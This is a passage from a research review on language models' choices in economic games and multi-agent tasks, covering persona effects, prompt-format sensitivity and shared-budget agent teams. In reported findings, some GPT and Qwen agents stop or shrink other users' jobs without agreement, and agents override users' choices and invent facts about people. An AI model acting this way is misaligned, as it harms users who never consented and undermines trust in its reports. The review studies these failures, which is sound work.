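Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than their test answers predicted. Muse and Qwen left their partners with little in the public goods game.

These "elicited" preferences were also choices, not the models' descriptions of their own values, so the gap is between two kinds of decision. Its cause is uncertain. The games involve several goals at once and present them differently from the tests, and Abels and colleagues did not vary these two things separately. They also used only one wording for each game and profile. Their method can't fully separate what a model values from how it makes mistakes.

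The researchers fitted their model to the choices in one game and used it to predict those in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as those made by assuming perfect play according to the persona's instructions. Choices in the collective-risk game were the most useful for prediction.

This is evidence of stability, but much of that stability may come from following a persona. The predictions covered 23 profiles with instructions to value very different things, and a model that follows its profile in two games will behave consistently in both. Without a persona, the main evidence that altruism is consistent is that the weight was near zero in all three games.

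### How far the word "trait" fits

People also behave differently in different situations, so some variation does not rule out traits in models. But a trait should preserve differences between individuals. If one model is bolder than another in one game, it should usually be bolder in the next, as most of the poker players were.

General traits describe models less well across a wider range of games. Affonso, who calls the models' patterns "strategic personalities", summarised the behaviour of the 25 models across the different games with two general dimensions, which captured only about 35% of the variation. Models that cooperated more in social dilemmas did not demand less when bargaining, so a user who picks a cooperative model may not get a mild negotiator.

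Small changes in how researchers ask can also affect a model's choices more than the supposed trait does. When Wang and colleagues had models choose from a list of answers instead of naming any number, the average choice changed significantly in 55% of the combinations of model and decision. Adding a persona changed it in 36% of comparisons, and adding a persona with an occupation changed it in 48%. The ultimatum offers collected by Araujo and Uhlig also varied with the stakes and the model's role, and a new release can behave very differently from its predecessor. Researchers therefore need to report the model version, the amount at stake and whom the model was acting for.

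A model can pursue a goal consistently within a task even if a different prompt would change that goal. Wang and colleagues also had the models divide 100 points in each of 25 rounds with changing exchange rates, either between two risky accounts or between themselves and another player. They scored how well the choices fitted a single stable preference, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.99 in both versions, while the averages in comparable human experiments range from 0.86 to 0.98. Personas did not affect these scores, although they often changed what the models chose in the other games.

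Compliance is the easiest of the three traits to defend, because it predicts how a model's choices will change when its instructions change. It has limits, since the "selfish" Llama still gave away 22% of its money. Risk preference has some support within a single kind of task, but none of these studies tested the same model versions on both a bomb task and poker. For altruism, the finding that GPT-4o gave $50 of $100 when it had no persona and could name any amount is reliable, but calling the model altruistic is a guess about what it would do elsewhere.

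## What behaviour in games says about behaviour outside them

Published rates of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can help someone choose a model to share a computing budget with other people's agents, or to book a scarce appointment, only if models behave roughly the same way outside games as in them. There are several reasons to doubt that they do, and a few recent experiments help to test this.

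### Games the models have read about

Heydari and Lore noted in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2024) that ChatGPT gives the textbook answer at once when asked about the prisoner's dilemma by name, because famous games are so common in training text, but may not when the same problem comes without a label. A model that repeats what it has read about a famous game may act quite differently in an unfamiliar situation with the same incentives.

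Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tried to separate memory from calculation by changing games so that the well-known result is no longer the best choice. In the ultimatum game, people often refuse offers below about a third of the total. In the changed version, a responder who refuses gets 40 of the 100 points instead of nothing, so the best choice is to refuse anything below 40. Offers between 30 and 40 help distinguish memory from calculation, because a responder who copies the human pattern accepts them, while one who works out the payoffs refuses.

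Twelve open models responded to the same fixed offers. In the changed game, where refusing earned 40 points, only a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 set its threshold where the payoffs required. It refused nearly every offer up to 37 and accepted 40 or more, and it was the only reasoning model in the group. Qwen3-32B looked most like a model relying on memory. It refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, earning 7 and 3 points less than if it had refused. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. It didn't respond to the payoffs, and it wasn't reproducing human behaviour either, since people refuse such offers.

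Prior exposure therefore explains only some of the errors. The models were also small, and the Qwen3 models ran with reasoning mode off, so frontier models would probably do better. But even a model that calculates well can match a description to the wrong familiar game. Claude Sonnet 5 may have done this when it read a reworded second-price auction and correctly solved a different auction.

### Format and order

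In game theory, two descriptions of the same payoffs are the same game. Heydari and Lore ran an early test of whether language models also treat them as the same. They placed four one-round games in five settings, such as dealing with a friend or with the leader of a foreign country, and told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to maximise their own benefit. GPT-3.5 responded mostly to the setting and hardly to the payoffs. GPT-4 gave the payoffs more weight but distinguished only two of the four games. Llama 2 told the games apart better but still took the setting into account.

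A player may have good reason to treat a friend differently from a foreign leader, but not to play differently because the instructions have a new layout. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, presented the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximising player in paragraph, bulleted-list and table form. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing ten-round prisoner's dilemmas cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. That difference is larger than the 70-point gap between the most and least cooperative of the 25 models that Affonso tested. The effect of format was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, roughly half as large for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and about 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds had little effect.

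Most changes of format have no clear effect, but it is hard to predict which ones will. Bin Tareaf found a significant change in behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons where only the presentation differed, and in 56 of 111 where the content differed. Among the 8, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. Among the content changes, telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points.

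A model that behaves much like people in one experiment may not do so in another. In the 121 one-round games of Cera Palatsi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 40% of the time on average and people 48%, with similar patterns across the games. In Bin Tareaf's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the same model cooperated 94% of the time, while averages in human studies range from 20% to 50%.

### Larger numbers and other languages

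*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tests two more changes that leave the incentives the same, multiplying the payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10 and writing the prompt in five languages. The game is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which points are penalties, so lower is better. Before scaling, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator 10. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 games with cooperative or selfish personas, and a classifier sorted each player's moves into one of four strategies.

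The share of players who always defected fell from about 39% with the smallest penalties to about 18% with the largest. GPT-4o changed most, from 49% to 21%, while Mistral hardly changed. The payoff-scaling paper contrasts this with an evolutionary model that predicts that 97% would always defect with the largest penalties. But that prediction comes from how the model's agents imitate one another, not from what a rational player would do. These agents copy better-scoring strategies more reliably when the differences in score are larger, so multiplying the payoffs strengthens selection.

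The models may have taken larger numbers to mean that more was at stake for both players. That can't be the whole explanation, because three small open models tended to cooperate most when the multiplier was 1 or 10, and some of them cooperated less at 100 or 1,000.

Constant defection also varied by language, from 22% of players in English to 30% in Arabic among the commercial models, and from about 10% in Vietnamese to 34% in Arabic among the open models. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) also found large differences between languages in repeated prisoner's dilemmas between attackers and defenders, with generally lower penalties in English. A company that tests an agent only in English may therefore misjudge how it will act for users who write in other languages.

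### Models that few people still use

Many game results come from models that are several releases old. The payoff-scaling paper appeared in 2026, but its commercial models date from 2024. The newest commercial models tested in this literature include Claude Sonnet 5 in auctions, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in the collective-risk game. Among large models from the three biggest developers, the newest tested in the prisoner's dilemma are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three developers have since released newer models.

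Cooperation changed so unevenly between releases in Affonso's games that old results are a poor guide to new models. GPT-5.2's response to a bulleted list shows that newer models are not reliably less sensitive to wording.

### A story laid over the payoffs

Deployed agents rarely see a payoff table and usually have to work out what is at stake from a description of the situation. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns 2×2 games into stories about AI risks. GPT-5.1 was used to pick out the entries involving several parties from 1,612 in a catalogue of such risks, and to match each to the one of six games it most resembled. GPT-5.1 then wrote the stories and filtered out weak ones, leaving 1,535. As a check, two people sorted 30 of the stories by type of game and agreed on 26.

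In one prisoner's dilemma, the model advises a defence minister who must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them rapidly, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits and Grok 4.1 Fast recommended rapid deployment.

Fifteen models, each playing against itself, made the choice with the highest combined payoff in 61% of cases. The rate was 47% in both the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, 57% in the stag hunt, 77% in chicken and 80% in pure coordination games. In the coordination games, some of the success came from choosing whichever option the prompt listed first. Shuffling the options in a version with stated payoffs lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points.

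The prisoner's dilemma results can be compared with Affonso's cooperation rates for six models that appear in both studies:

| Model | Repeated games (Affonso) | Prisoner's dilemma stories (Cobben and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 49% |

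The Claude models come first in both columns, but the Google and OpenAI models swap order. A buyer who chose Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-5 Mini based on the repeated games would have picked the less cooperative model for the stories. The number of rounds probably explains part of the reversal, since Gemini 3 Pro also defected in the last round of every game in Affonso's study. It can't explain why GPT-5 Mini cooperates so much more in a single round.

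The stories make a large difference to what models choose. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time. When they kept the stories and added the numerical payoffs, the share of choices with the highest combined payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points on average. GPT-5 models were among those that changed most, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed.

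A story and a bare payoff table test different things. The table tests whether a model can find the highest-scoring action. In the weapons story, the model may also care about civilians, or object to autonomous weapons whatever the rival does. If so, it may prefer to limit them, and the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma for that model. Written reasoning from four models fits this explanation. The models expressed concern for everyone's welfare more often before choosing what was best for the group, and mentioned maximising payoffs more often before making other choices.

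The stories are closer to the text a deployed agent reads, but the model still gives only one hypothetical answer to each. An agent that recommends restraint to an imaginary minister may act differently when it has tools and a user waiting for results.

Cobben and colleagues also added descriptions of institutions to the prompts, such as a contract, side payments or a trusted mediator. The share of choices that were best for the group rose by 3 percentage points with contracts and 31 with a mediator, with the others in between. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the one Tewolde and colleagues found when models designed and voted on their own mechanisms. The mediator in the stories recommends an action to each side, so much of its effect may come from models following a trusted party's advice. In the game of chicken, crashes rose from 6% of cases to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages,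 as models often drove straight on when they learned that the other side would swerve.

### From game scores to team reports

Kumar and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether game scores carry over to other tasks. They had the 41 open models from their group games analyse data. Copies of one model formed four small teams that worked in sequence. Each team analysed a data set or built on the previous team's work, and the last wrote a report. The tasks included finding faults in sensor readings and identifying signs of disease in patient data. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew the right answers.

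All four teams paid for their tokens from a shared budget of between $0.50 and $10, so a wasteful team could leave too little for the next team. The researchers ran 17,388 simulations under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. GPT-5.4-mini scored each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The "quality" score depended mostly on whether the report included features such as numerical results and statistical tests.

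The table shows how much the scores differed when a model's average in one game was one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the analysis stayed the same. The controls included model size, whether the model was a reasoning variant, and benchmark results for instruction-following, knowledge and mathematics.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
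| Withdraws more in the team-production game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Makes more effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Gives more to its group in the public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Pays more in the collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Takes more from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Takes more when players can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

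All these associations except the +0.043 are statistically clear by the paper's own measure. But they don't support the paper's summary that models which cooperate in games write better reports. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. The last two rows describe nearly the same game but have opposite signs, which often happens when a regression includes two closely related measures. A model that took one standard deviation more in both versions would score 0.13 higher for quality and 0.35 higher for completeness, but about 0.05 lower for accuracy.

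The team-production game gives the most consistent result, but its meaning is unclear. Ten players in two groups of five withdraw units from a pool of 200 to do their part of the work. A group's output is 1,000 times the share of the pool that remains, multiplied by *w*/10 for each member, where *w* is that member's withdrawal. If both groups produce at least 50, every player earns 20 minus their own withdrawal. When everyone withdraws 5, each group produces 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 23 and the project fails. When everyone withdraws 6, each group produces about 54 and each player earns 14. Withdrawing 10 is wasteful, but withdrawing too little makes the project fail, so a low average withdrawal can reflect either good judgement or a failure to contribute.

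The evidence is also weaker than 17,388 independent cases would provide. Each model's game scores are the same in every simulation, so there are effectively only 41 cases, and the analysis uses eleven measures that vary only between models. The published equation has no separate term for other differences between models, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

One part of the experiment comes closer to testing cause and effect. Asking models to consider what others believe and intend had improved their play in the games. It also made their reports slightly more complete, but no more accurate and no better in quality. Kumar and colleagues claim only a predictive association. Cheap games may help screen models before an expensive trial, but someone would first have to show that the associations hold for models outside these 41.

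### One agent for each user

In Kumar and colleagues' teams, every agent worked on the same report. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people, which is closer to a social dilemma. It compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent, the coordinator, serve everyone. The models it tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are newer than most of those in the game studies.

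In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share a token budget that is too small for all their jobs. Teams of agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 12% with Claude Sonnet 5. Coordinators achieved 64% and 32%, respectively.

Sharing a token budget looks like a common-pool game, since each token one agent spends leaves less for the others. But many agents did nothing, whereas we would expect selfish players to rush to spend the tokens. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. This failure can't show up in a standard game, because the harness prompts every player for a move in every round.

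GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. This resembles defection, but a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the combined payoff, whereas runs with this interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. The gains came with losses for users who had not agreed to give anything up. Some users might do worse under the plan with the highest total value because their jobs are the least important, so they would face a conflict over who gives way rather than a social dilemma.

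The other three settings point mostly to failures of coordination or care:

| What users share | What went wrong | Kind of failure | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Many agents never acted, and some stopped others' jobs | Coordination, with some conflict | A lead agent that ranked jobs by value |
| Time before a software release | Teams handled changes in the wrong order | Coordination | Telling agents the order of priority |
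| Clinic calendar | Agents offered urgent patients a later date or other help | Care | Instructions to book a same-day visit and act on what they heard |
| Group order or booking | Agents confirmed it before reading messages | Coordination | Blocking confirmation while messages were unread |

In the clinic, making room for an urgent patient means moving a routine appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded in about 70% of cases and their coordinator in 84%. Clearer instructions raised the teams' success rate to 95%. If the agents had been competing for slots on behalf of their own patients, telling them to book more firmly would probably have made the results worse. Opus 5 teams also did better when their agents couldn't message one another, so more communication was not the solution.

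In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had read it before ordering in only about half to two-thirds of cases. Among Opus 5 teams that had failed, 73% honoured the request on a second attempt when agents had to read their messages before confirming, compared with 46% when nothing changed.

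Agents in these groups also overrode other users' choices and invented facts about people. Paliskara and colleagues did not show that this behaviour caused the poor results, and they used Claude models to identify the invented facts without checking the models' judgements against people's. The comparison with a coordinator is also of limited practical use because a coordinator sees every user's request at once, which isn't possible when the users are strangers or competitors who want to keep their information private.

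### A team with one goal

When every agent in a team has the same goal, there is no social dilemma, but the team can still do worse than one agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% at $4,000 each would average $1,080 across all 100. The models had to choose between safety and cost.

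In one task, either a single agent wrote a whole program or a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on the other, even though both tasks were realistic.

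Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. Across models, the single agent outscored the team by 24 points, but by only 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours. The model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's results, which may have made the link between behaviour and performance look stronger, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap clearly for only one model.

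This failure would be a social dilemma if doing the repair left an agent worse off, so that each preferred to leave it to someone else. Nothing in the set-up penalised an agent for doing the work or rewarded the agents separately. They stayed within their assigned tasks, which is often what a user wants, and none was assigned to check the whole program. Neither reviewing one another's code nor a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements and give one coder responsibility for the finished program, with authority to change any part of it.
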